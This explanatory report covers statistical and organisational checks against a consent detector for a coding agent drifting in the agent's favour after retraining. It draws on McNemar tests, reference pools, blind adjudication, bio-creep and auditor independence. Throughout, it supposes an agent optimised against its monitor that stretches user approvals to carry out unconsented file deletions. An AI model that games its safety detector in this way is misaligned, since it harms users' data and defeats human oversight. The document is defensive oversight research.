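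Article 12 requires systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the copy in *Article 12*, published by the law firm Mishcon, the logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring after release and during operation. These logs would probably include the consent detector's verdicts, but they might not show who asked a reviewer to change a label.

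None of the three articles applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by certain EU product rules. It amended other parts of Article 10 but did not change the passages on labelling, logging and feedback loops.

A consent detector for a coding agent may well fall outside the high-risk category. Even for a high-risk system, Article 10 does not require a record of each label, so a company might comply by giving a general description of its labelling process. It is also unclear whether a detector that developers retrain offline every month "continues to learn" in the sense of Article 15.

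## How can one test whether a retrained detector favours the policy?

Before releasing a new version of the consent detector, a team can run the old and new versions on the same deletions and count the verdicts that change. This needs no labels. If the new version lets through more of the agent's deletions but not more of those by other tools, the change favours the agent. People then have to judge the changed cases to find out whether the change also corrects mistakes.

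### Counting flips in each direction

Suppose both versions score 1,000 of the agent's deletions, a random sample that developers kept out of training:

| | New detector blocks | New detector allows |
|---|---|---|
| Old detector blocks | 140 | 60 |
| Old detector allows | 20 | 780 |

The new detector clears 60 flags and adds 20, so the share it blocks falls from 20% to 16%. The 920 deletions with unchanged verdicts contain no information about which version is more lenient. If neither were, each of the 80 flips would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. *McNemar's test*, which the statistician Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, measures how far the flips depart from an even split. With $b$ flags cleared and $c$ added,

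$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}} = \frac{60-20}{\sqrt{80}} \approx 4.5$$

Chance alone would produce such a large imbalance in the agent's favour less than once in 100,000 tests. Treating the two block rates as if they came from separate samples would give a $z$ of only 2.3, because that calculation leaves out the fact that the two versions agree on most items.

The formula is an approximation, and the choice of test matters when there are few flips. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) discusses a medical study with seven changes in one direction and one in the other. The formula gives a two-sided p-value of 0.034, while an exact calculation from coin-toss probabilities gives 0.070. The paper recommends the *mid-p* version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result and gives 0.039 for this study. Its false-alarm rate never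 exceeded the intended 5% in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. The exact test's rate stayed below 4%, which made it more likely to miss real differences.

The total number of flips is a poor warning sign. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, used a one-sided McNemar test to check whether making language models more efficient had made them less accurate. Rerunning the same Llama model flipped 1.3% of its answers between correct and incorrect, and changes of hardware or software that should have made no difference flipped up to 2.8%. Two more efficient versions of the model flipped 8.7% and 9.0% of answers. In the first, the flips nearly balanced and accuracy did not fall, but the second lost 0.8 percentage points of accuracy, which the test clearly detected.

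In that study, each flip was between a right and a wrong answer, so an imbalance meant that the model had got better or worse. The consent detector's flips are between "block" and "allow", so until someone labels them as right or wrong, an imbalance shows only that the detector has become more lenient or stricter.

### How many flips does ordinary retraining cause?

*Predictive churn* is the share of items on which two successive models disagree. It is 8% in the example. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) illustrates that churn is hard to infer from accuracy. If one classifier is 90% accurate and its successor 91%, they may disagree on as few as 1% of items, or as many as 19% if the successor fixes every old mistake and makes entirely new ones. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves that churn cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates, but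 can be small or even zero at any accuracy.

Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg (2023), in *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction*, try to reduce churn by keeping the old model and combining its predictions with the new one's. This could preserve correct blocks that retraining would otherwise lose, but it could also preserve the old detector's false alarms, so low churn is not a sensible goal in itself.

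A team can measure its own baseline for flips by refitting the detector on a random resample of the *old* labels. Any flips then come from chance in the data or the training run, because no labels have changed. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) used one extra model of this kind to predict which items would flip on retraining. This worked better than using a single model's uncertainty on every chemistry dataset it tested.

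The baseline also accounts for variation between training runs, which McNemar's test ignores because it treats the two detectors as fixed and only the deletions as a random sample. A $z$ of 4.5 shows that this new version is more lenient on the agent's deletions, but an unlucky training run could have caused that. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin et al., 2025) makes the same distinction between certifying one trained model and certifying the procedure that produced it. If several refits on the old labels each change the total number of flags by at most five in either direction, while several refits on the new labels each clear 35 to 45 more flags than they add, the new labels caused the shift. Refits that each leave out one source of labels can then help locate the cause.

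### Subtracting the change on a reference pool

The new detector may have become more lenient towards everyone. To check, the team scores a reference pool of 1,000 deletions made by people and other tools. Suppose the new detector clears 22 flags there and adds 18:

$$z = \frac{22-18}{\sqrt{40}} \approx 0.6$$

Chance could easily produce that. The net shift towards allowing is 4.0 percentage points on the agent's deletions and 0.4 points on the reference pool, so the *policy-specific shift* is

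$$D = \frac{60-20}{1000} - \frac{22-18}{1000} = 0.036$$

or 3.6 percentage points. The team should test this difference directly. The standard error of each pool's shift follows from its share of flips and its net shift, and combining the two gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.080-0.040^2}{1000} + \frac{0.040-0.004^2}{1000}} \approx 0.011$$

The difference therefore has a $z$ of about 3.3 and a 95% interval of roughly 1.5 to 5.7 points. This step is necessary because a significant result in the agent's pool and a non-significant one in the reference pool do not by themselves show favouritism. For example, $z$ is 2.4 with 30 cleared and 14 added in one pool, and 1.9 with 26 cleared and 14 added in the other. Only the first exceeds the usual cut-off of 1.96, but the shifts differ by only 0.4 points.

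### Other explanations for the difference

The calculation can mislead if the items are poorly chosen. A sample of contested blocks, for example, can only produce flips in the agent's favour, so the items have to be sampled without regard to either detector's verdicts.

Counting repeated cases separately overstates the evidence. Suppose the agent tends to make four similar deletions in a session and the detector flips all four together. The 80 flips then amount to about 20 independent ones, and the $z$ of 4.5 falls to about 2.2. Sampling one deletion per session avoids this.

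Changed prompts and harder tasks matter most when a team compares this month's block rate with last month's. Users may have started to write clearer requests, or the agent may have moved to projects where consent is harder to establish. Scoring the same stored sessions with both versions of the detector removes these differences. If developers have also changed a model judge's instructions, they can separate the effect of that change from the effect of retraining with the four-way comparison used for a changed definition.

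Even on identical items, changing the threshold can look like a policy-specific shift. Suppose developers raise the detector's blocking threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 without retraining it. If 60 of the agent's deletions score between those values but only 20 of the reference deletions do, the shifts are 6 and 2 points, so $D$ is 4 points. To isolate the effect of retraining, the team can set the new detector's threshold so that it blocks as many reference deletions as the old one did, then count the flips again.

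The team can also compare deletions that the old detector scored similarly. If the new version clears half of the deletions that scored between 0.5 and 0.6 in each pool, it treats similar cases alike, and the agent benefits because more of its deletions fall in that range. This could still be harmful, since training against the detector may have pushed the agent's deletions there. Matching on old scores shows how the shift arose, but the unmatched figure still measures how much the agent gained.

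Finally, the reference pool has to resemble the agent's work without sharing its exploit. If the pool contains only deletions that users approved by name, new labels for vague approvals would hardly change its flags, so $D$ could be large even if those labels affected every tool equally. A pool from another agent that also stretches approvals could make $D$ too small. If the new detector cleared 56 flags in that pool and added 20, $D$ would be only 0.4 points, although both agents had gained. It therefore helps to use several pools, such as deletions made by people, by unrelated tools, and by a version of the agent from before developers optimized it against the detector, working on the same tasks.

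### Were the cleared cases really violations?

A good correction could also produce a policy-specific shift of 3.6 points. Suppose the agent creates scratch folders for its own use and deletes them when it finishes, which other tools rarely do. If the old detector wrongly blocked many of these deletions, its false alarms would be concentrated on the agent's outputs, and fixing them would help the agent much more than other tools. The flip counts show the direction of the change, but determining whether it increased or reduced errors requires new evidence about the individual cases.

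The team can get that evidence by *blind adjudication* of the flips:

1. Mix the 120 flips from both pools with, say, 80 deletions whose verdicts did not change.
2. Remove the detectors' scores and verdicts, the earlier labels and the name of the tool, then shuffle the cases.
3. Have people with no stake in the release decide each case under a definition fixed in advance, asking users what they agreed to wherever possible.
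4. Record all the decisions before revealing which way each case had flipped.

The unchanged deletions keep adjudicators from assuming that every case is disputed. If some of them have well-established answers, the team can also use those to estimate the adjudicators' error rate. Afterwards, the team can check the blinding by asking adjudicators to guess which way each case flipped. The blinding has failed if they guess much better than chance.

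Now compare two possible results for the 60 flags that the new detector cleared on the agent's deletions. In one, adjudicators find that 5 were real violations, and in the other, 40. Suppose that 12 of the 20 added flags were real violations in both:

| | 5 of 60 were violations | 40 of 60 were violations |
|---|---|---|
| Violations newly allowed | 5 | 40 |
| Violations newly blocked | 12 | 12 |
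| Change in missed violations | −7 | +28 |
| Consented deletions newly allowed | 55 | 20 |
| Consented deletions newly blocked | 8 | 8 |
| Change in wrongful blocks | −47 | −12 |

With 5 newly allowed violations, the new detector makes fewer errors of both kinds, so it is a correction even though it strongly favours the agent. With 40, it misses 28 more violations and makes 12 fewer wrongful blocks per 1,000 deletions. If the agent makes 100,000 deletions a month, the new detector would allow about 500 violations that the old one blocked in the first case and 4,000 in the second. McNemar's $z$ of 4.5 and the 3.6-point shift are the same in both cases.

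The team should test the two kinds of error separately. Of the 80 verdicts that flipped, the new detector is wrong on 48 and right on 32, and a test of overall accuracy gives a $z$ of only 1.8. Among real violations alone, it newly allows 40 and newly blocks 12, which gives a $z$ of 3.9.

Adjudicating only the flips means the team labels 200 cases instead of 2,000. But it measures only the change in errors, not how many errors each version makes. An exploit that both versions allow never causes a flip, so the test cannot find it. Blinding also can't correct a mistaken reading that all the adjudicators share, so step 3 relies on users' answers.

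### When every retraining passes

This test can miss small shifts when each retraining is tested separately. Suppose each retraining changes the detector's verdict on 40 of the agent's 1,000 deletions and removes five more flags than it adds. Then $z$ is about 0.8, so no single version looks suspicious.

A *sign test* looks only at the direction of each version's policy-specific shift. If every retraining were equally likely to lean either way, the chance that eight out of eight would favour the agent is

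$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^8 = \frac{1}{256}$$

or about 0.4%. The chance of at least seven out of eight is 9 in 256, or 3.5%. The test needs no assumption about the size of each shift, but it also can't distinguish eight trivial shifts from eight serious ones. It is not very sensitive either. If each retraining had an 80% chance of favouring the agent, all eight would do so only 17% of the time. The team also has to decide in advance which versions to count, because somebody who picks the starting point afterwards can usually find a run.

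Comparing the latest version with the first uses more of the evidence. After eight retrainings, the latest version has cleared 40 more flags than it added. If no deletion flipped twice, the two versions disagree on 320 deletions and $z$ is $40/\sqrt{320} \approx 2.2$. If many flipped back and only 120 still differ, $z$ is 3.7. The team can also set a *cumulative budget*, for example by rejecting any version whose policy-specific shift from the first version exceeds 2 points. If the reference pool doesn't move, steps of half a point use up this budget after four retrainings, whereas a limit of 1 point per retraining would allow them indefinitely.

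Medical statisticians call this kind of gradual decline *bio-creep*. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated a developer whose updates alternated between losing 2.5 points of sensitivity (the share of real cases a test catches) while gaining 1.25 points of specificity (the share of healthy people it clears), and the reverse. Under a rule that compared each update only with the last approved version, average sensitivity fell from 78.8% to 71.5%, and specificity fell by almost as much. Under a rule that compared each update with every previously approved version, average sensitivity ended at 77.8%.

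Comparing only with the first version worked about as well in that simulation but did badly in one where the software improved before it started to fluctuate. The first version was weak, with a sensitivity of 69.7%, so almost any later version could pass. With this comparison the software ended at 74.9%, compared with 79.9% under the rule that used all approved versions. A budget measured from the first detector has the same weakness if that detector was poor.

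Hamm and Zhang (2026), in *TAME*, prove a general version of this result for systems that improve themselves in repeated rounds. They score each category of task separately and allow each update to lose at most $\eta$ in any category. If the rule compares an update with the current version, $k$ updates can together lose $k\eta$. If it compares with the starting score, or with the best score so far, the total loss stays below

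$$\eta + 2\varepsilon$$

however many updates pass, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest estimation error. In an experiment where a language model edited prompts, some category had dropped too far at some point in 13 of 30 runs without such a check, while average scores rose. None of these losses was visible in the final prompt. No run lost a category when the rule used the starting score, and none did when it used the best score so far. A detector team should therefore test every version it releases, and test kinds of deletion separately.

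The guarantee is loose at realistic sample sizes. With five kinds of deletion and 1,000 test cases of each, the formula gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 5.5 points for a single decision at 95% confidence, so the bound allows 11 points of loss on top of $\eta$. The distribution of the agent's deletions also changes over time, and *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that earlier protections against bio-creep control error rates only if the data keep coming from the same distribution.

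### How mistakes add up at repeated gates

Each acceptance gate also has some chance of approving a bad version by mistake. Wu and colleagues limit the total by dividing one error budget over all the tests. For example, the $k$-th test can use the level

$$\alpha_k = \frac{0.05}{k(k+1)}$$

These levels never add up to more than 0.05, however many tests follow, so the chance of ever approving an update that is no improvement stays below 5%. The drawback is that later tests must meet stricter levels, such as 0.0007 for the eighth.

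In one experiment by Wu and colleagues, a program repeatedly adjusted a method for numerical integration over 40 rounds. A quick check on eight problems approved at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. Adding a confirmation test on up to 1,024 fresh comparisons reduced this to zero but used about nine times the resources. Dividing an error budget across the tests made no visible difference here, because confirming each change at an ordinary 5% level also produced no mistakes. In noisier simulations, the budget cut the share of runs with a mistake from 3–4% to about 0.2%, but it also led to more useful changes being rejected. Wu and colleagues warn that an error budget cannot correct for contaminated test data or a changed evaluator. It therefore would not help if the adjudicators' standards had shifted.

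Such mistakes can build up slowly. In one environment, a significance test used by So and colleagues accepted 4% of proposed safeguard deletions, compared with 48% under a rule that only required a better score. Even so, they calculate a 19% chance that an agent would lose its protection within 64 rounds. The test was also so cautious that it would have accepted a real improvement of 7.5 percentage points only 8% of the time.

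In *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, Scrivens (2026) found a similar trade-off in a simulated robot that had to avoid obstacles. A gate accepted or rejected each of 500 successive random changes to the robot's controller. A fixed classifier wrongly accepted 37% of unsafe changes on average. Its false-acceptance rates over the 500 steps added up to 183.6, the number of unsafe changes it would be expected to accept if every proposed change were unsafe. A classifier retrained along the way had a total of only 13.5, but it soon began rejecting every change and accepted only about 1% of safe changes on average.

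Scrivens's *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) explains why. If the evidence for safe and unsafe changes follows two overlapping bell curves, $\Delta$ standard deviations apart, then a gate used $N$ times with a total risk budget $B$ can accept at most this share of safe changes:

$$\Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(B/N) + \Delta\bigr)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 100 gates and a budget of 0.05, this comes to 1% when $\Delta$ is 1, 39% when it is 3, and 96% when it is 5.

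This is less discouraging for detector retraining. Scrivens measured separations below 0.1 in three standard simulated control tasks, where the gates could use only the information in the controller's parameters. But a detector team can gather more evidence, and testing four times as many deletions doubles $\Delta$. Scrivens's proofs also apply specifically to gates on changes to a system's parameters, and the paper treats reward models only as an analogy.

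Collecting more results from the same test cannot reveal a loss that the test doesn't measure. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) construct a series of programs that solve ten tasks under a time limit. The first program solves all ten correctly but too slowly to score. Each update makes the program fast enough on one more task but breaks its solution to another. After five updates, the measured score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of correct solutions has fallen from 10 to 5. They suggest occasionally evaluating with a larger budget. For the consent detector, this could mean asking some users again a month later, when they have had time to notice missing files.

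### How large must the test be?

Passing the test means little if it was too small to detect a harmful shift. For pools of equal size, a one-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a policy-specific shift $D$ when each pool contains about

$$n = \frac{(1.64+0.84)^2\,(f_P+f_R)}{D^2}$$

deletions, where $f_P$ and $f_R$ are the shares that flip in the policy's pool and the reference pool. With the 8% and 4% from the worked example, detecting a shift of 3.6 points takes about 570 deletions in each pool. Detecting 1 point takes about 7,400, and half a point takes nearly 30,000.

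If a gate approves every version that shows no significant shift, a small test makes approval easier, and so does a stricter significance level. Suppose the estimated shift is 0.4 points, with the same standard error of 1.1 points as before. The result is far from significant, but the one-sided 95% upper limit is 2.2 points. A safer gate would put the burden of proof on the new version by approving it only if that upper limit is below the tolerated shift. Small tests would then lead to rejections, and a stricter level would make approval harder, which is how Wu and colleagues' error budget is meant to work. However, requiring strong evidence can also block real improvements when they are small. *PACE* (2026), a test for self-improving agents that developers can check after every new case, kept only 78% of a moderate improvement for this reason.

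A test can use fewer items if it favours those likely to flip. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times with some randomness and found that it was always right or always wrong on 5,604 of 12,032 questions. Dropping such questions nearly halved the test while keeping 89% of the flips caused by one of the model's lower-compute versions. But the old detector confidently blocked the deletion of the raw measurements, so random noise would rarely flip that verdict, though a laundered label could. A safety team should therefore keep some confidently judged deletions in the test.

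Realistic flip rates for safety detectors are hard to find in this work. Kübler and colleagues compared language models, Feng and colleagues simulated medical software, and Scrivens tested gates for simulated controllers. None of them ran the full test, with a reference pool and blind adjudication of the flips, on a deployed safety detector. A team planning this test would have to estimate flip rates from earlier versions of its own detector or from refits on old labels.

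## Who should control the labels and approve a new detector?

A test for favourable drift offers little protection if the team that wants to ship the coding agent also picks the test cases, labels them and decides what counts as a pass. Accountants deal with a similar problem through *separation of duties*, which means dividing a task so that nobody can cause harm by acting alone. For example, the person who orders goods does not also approve the payment.

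For the consent detector, the four powers to divide are choosing which deletions people label, setting the labels, defining consent, and deciding whether a new version replaces the old one.

### Which combinations are dangerous?

Choosing cases, setting labels and defining consent can each affect both the training data and the acceptance test. The table shows what the shipping team could do with just one of these powers if everyone else worked honestly:

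| Power | Over the training data only | Over the acceptance test too |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing cases | The team sends mostly contested blocks for labelling. Randomly drawn test cases reveal the extra misses. | The team leaves vague approvals out of the test, so the extra misses never show up. |
| Setting labels | The team marks vague approvals as consented. Independent test labels reveal the extra misses. | The test contains the same lax labels, so misses appear to fall. |
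| Defining consent | The team widens the definition. A test under the old text reveals the extra misses. | Honest labellers apply the wider text everywhere, and the detector appears to improve. |

If a power covers the test as well as the training data, the team needs no other power to get a looser detector accepted. If it covers only the training data, the change shows up in the test, so the team would also need the power to accept the detector despite the result. The power to accept detectors is weaker on its own because the team can't loosen the detector directly, but it could keep asking for refits until one happened to be lenient.

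The definition needs the most protection. If someone widens it, the detector will learn to allow the deletion of the raw measurements, even if labellers apply the new wording and approvers check the results without error.

If the manager responsible for the launch also sets the reviewers' pay, the launch and review teams may behave like one team even if the organisation chart shows them as separate.

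### The auditor trial in Gujarat

Strong evidence that independence changes findings comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants that may pollute heavily have to submit a yearly audit, and each plant chooses and pays its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to change this for 233 of 473 plants, chosen at random, over two years. The new system had four parts:

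1. **Random assignment.** The researchers drew an auditor for each plant by lot, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. **Central payment.** Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a common pool. This covered the average cost of the measurements and left a small margin.
3. **Back-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about the back-checks but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
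4. **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other 240 plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of these plants, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements under both systems. For dust from boiler chimneys, they looked at how many readings fell just inside the legal limit, between 75% and 100% of it:

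| | Auditors' readings | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the dust limit, while back-checks found that 59% were. Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the limits was 28.8 percentage points higher in the auditors' reports than in the back-checks. The new system reduced this gap by 23.4 points, or 81%. Plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

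Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. When Duflo and colleagues compared the same firms' reports under each system, the effect on reported pollution remained, so it did not come from better auditors joining the new system.

The old system already had rules for auditors. They needed technical qualifications, had to be recertified every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost around 40,000. Many auditors evidently did not take all the readings.

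The researchers introduced the changes together, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Random assignment removes the reward for a reputation for leniency, but it is not enough if the fee doesn't cover the work. A higher fee without back-checks leaves room for side payments. They also report non-experimental evidence that pay for accuracy helped in its own right.

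For the consent detector, the same design would mean that an office outside the product team assigns cases to reviewers at random, pays them from its own budget, and back-checks a sample of their labels by asking users. The fee matters here too, because even a fully independent reviewer can't contact the user if they are paid for only two minutes with a transcript. Back-checks can be effective even when the sample is modest. If the office checks a random 20% of labels, a reviewer who wrongly clears ten violations has a $1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 89\%$ chance of having at least one of them checked.

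Some of this may not transfer to reviews of AI behaviour. Auditors in Gujarat invented readings to keep their clients, but AI reviewers' errors are probably more often honest mistakes, which changing who pays the reviewers would not prevent. Back-checks should catch both kinds of error, but they may be harder to do on AI behaviour, because a user may no longer remember what they agreed to, whereas an engineer can measure a chimney again.

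### Effective challenge in banking

Banks use models to estimate losses and decide on loans, and US regulators expect somebody to question those models. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, with a shorter text, SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the central idea of *effective challenge*, which is critical analysis by people with the expertise to judge a model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing to get it changed. The expert testers who felt uneasy about OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update had the expertise, but not enough influence to stop the launch.

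The new guidance puts less weight on formal separation. The 2011 text detailed reporting lines, pay and explicit authority to challenge developers, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Under the new guidance, the quality of validation depends on "the rigor and effectiveness of the review rather than on organizational structure". It still warns of conflicts of interest between the groups that develop and validate models.

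Gujarat's old audit system had demanding rules on paper but still produced false reports, which is a reason to doubt that rigour can replace structure. This evidence isn't decisive, because the trial changed the auditors' incentives and the checks on their work at the same time.

Supervisors will not criticise banks merely for departing from the guidance. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", although its principles apply to other AI models. A bank's consent detector might therefore be covered if it were an ordinary classifier, but not if it were a language model doing the same job. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the notice from one of the other two agencies, announces a forthcoming request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an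 opinion piece in American Banker, predicts that until then examiners will keep asking banks what effective challenge they apply to these systems.

### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows a kind of separation in time. Under a *predetermined change control plan*, a manufacturer describes future changes to a device's AI model when it applies for authorization. The plan has three parts:

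- a description of the intended changes
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each update, including the results it must achieve
- an assessment of the benefits and risks

Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without applying again. Significant changes outside the plan generally need a new application.

A plan for the consent detector might allow monthly refits under version 3 of the definition, as long as misses on the sealed anchors stay below a fixed limit and the total shift in the agent's favour stays within its budget. A wider definition of consent would fall outside the plan and need a full review. The main benefit is that the team sets the limits before it has a particular version to defend.

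The people who write such a plan can't anticipate an exploit that nobody has seen, and they may also set bad limits. In the simulated medical updates described earlier, software slowly got worse under a fixed rule that compared each version only with the last approved one.

### What AI developers do now

Information about what outside evaluators may see at an AI company is easier to find than information about who inside it may relabel a case or approve a new classifier. The available accounts suggest that developers keep most of the four powers. The team behind OpenAI's moderation classifier both selected cases for labelling and audited the labellers. In Anthropic's exercise with Apollo Research, Apollo supplied the unseen test attacks, which took one power away from the developers, but Anthropic still decided whether to release the revised permission classifier.

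Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the company's review before internal deployment, evaluations of its monitoring, and classifiers that block actions in internal use. It also contains an updated threshold for AI-automated research. The new threshold wasn't necessarily too lax, but Anthropic both set it and judged whether its models had reached it. The report also includes a review of the misalignment assessment by Anthropic's own model, Claude. A model may well spot errors in the assessment, but its approval can't count as an independent verdict on models of its own family.

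Outside evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced AI models, provide some of the missing independence. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risks from AI agents used inside the companies. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the catastrophic risk from automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models was very low, and found that the company's report did not adequately support this conclusion.

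One of METR's later reviews, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it redacted nothing.

The evaluators saw much more for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that staff equivalent to two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks on the work and held about fifteen interviews. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the evaluators still lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could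 help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence.

In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Separation of duties should produce this kind of disagreement. But unlike in Gujarat, there was no comparison group, and the reviews dealt with a company's overall risk claims, not with a detector's labels.

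In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto the six evaluators' conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

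In December, the White House published dates for the voluntary accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had signed in September. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists the commitments:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls |
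| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The auditors have no deadline. The listed commitments include nothing about who may change a detector's labels or definition, so whether the audits cover such changes depends on what each company asks its auditor to examine.

### The case against strict separation

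Complete separation would make detectors worse. A detector team needs the agent's latest sessions, because a detector retrained on old ones will miss new behaviour. The team also needs help from the people who built the agent, who may be the first to notice that it has started to treat approvals as covering more than they do. The bank guidance likewise encourages the managers and staff who use a model to question its results and contribute to its development.

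Approval also takes time, during which known errors remain. Suppose a proposed fix would prevent 200 unconsented deletions a week, and full approval takes four weeks. Waiting then costs 800 deletions. But the proposed fix might really be favourable drift that lets through 300 more a week, and releasing it at once would then cost 1,200 before the approvers stopped it. If $p$ is the probability that the fix is good, immediate release does less harm when

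$$800p > 1200(1-p)$$

or when $p$ is above 60%. If a quick anchor test could catch a bad version after one week, a mistake would cost only 300 deletions and the break-even point would fall to about 27%. Faster detection and an easy way to restore the old version can therefore justify a lighter gate.

Independent reviewers can also lose their independence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can take back. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. METR has published criticisms of Anthropic's reports, which counts against the harshest version of this argument. But an evaluator that depends on a company for access has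 a reason to avoid serious conflict with it, even if it never acts on that reason.

A more familiar form of dependence is financial. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, though it did receive free use of the company's models. Anthropic does pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company says pooled or government funding would be better, which is close to what Gujarat tried. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report.

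A formal right to request a review helps only if someone uses it. The newsletter writer thezvi reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in Anthropic's governance, could request an outside review of the August report but had not done so.

A more basic objection, from Cotra (2026) in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is that auditors need claims they can check, but AI companies don't make standardized claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and there are no settled methods for measuring it. This is a serious problem for audits of a whole company. A consent detector should be easier to audit, because its developers can make a narrow claim such as "misses at most 5% of unconsented deletions under version 3 of the definition". An auditor can test this claim by drawing sessions at random and asking users.

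### Separating the test instead of the whole team

Most of the protection comes from keeping the shipping team away from the acceptance test. It can still contribute freely to the training data, where its knowledge is most useful. One workable arrangement gives the test to a small evaluation group with no stake in the launch:

| Power | What the shipping team may do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing cases | Submit any session for training | The detector team chooses training cases. The evaluation group draws test cases at random and adds known exploits. |
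| Setting labels | Contest a label and give a reason | Randomly assigned reviewers set labels. The evaluation group asks users about a sample. |
| Defining consent | Propose new wording | Someone whose pay and targets don't depend on the launch decides, after seeing results under both texts. |
| Accepting the detector | See the overall results | The evaluation group decides, using limits written before the refit. |

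The evaluation group can quickly approve routine refits that stay within these limits, much as the FDA does with planned changes. It can then spend its time on new definitions and unusual shifts.

Urgent fixes need a separate route. The bank guidance allows for cases where a bank has to use a model before validation is complete, and recommends telling the people affected about its limitations, restricting its use or watching it more closely. A team could release an urgent fix to the consent detector for some users only, and have it expire after two weeks unless the evaluation group approves it. Fixes that only add blocks carry less risk of favourable drift, so they could go out to everyone at once. They should also expire unless approved, because users who face many needless blocks may switch the detector off.

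A company with five employees can't staff all these roles. It can still write down its limits before each refit and pay an outside firm to hold the sealed anchors and contact users. The company should pay the firm's full fee whether or not the detector passes, and the fee should cover the cost of reaching those users.

Managers may sometimes have a good reason to release a detector that failed its test, for example because the old one is worse. METR's terms for the November assessment suggest a way to handle this. Anthropic could withhold evidence, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended on that evidence. Similarly, managers could overrule the evaluation group, provided the group was free to report the decision to the board and any outside auditor.
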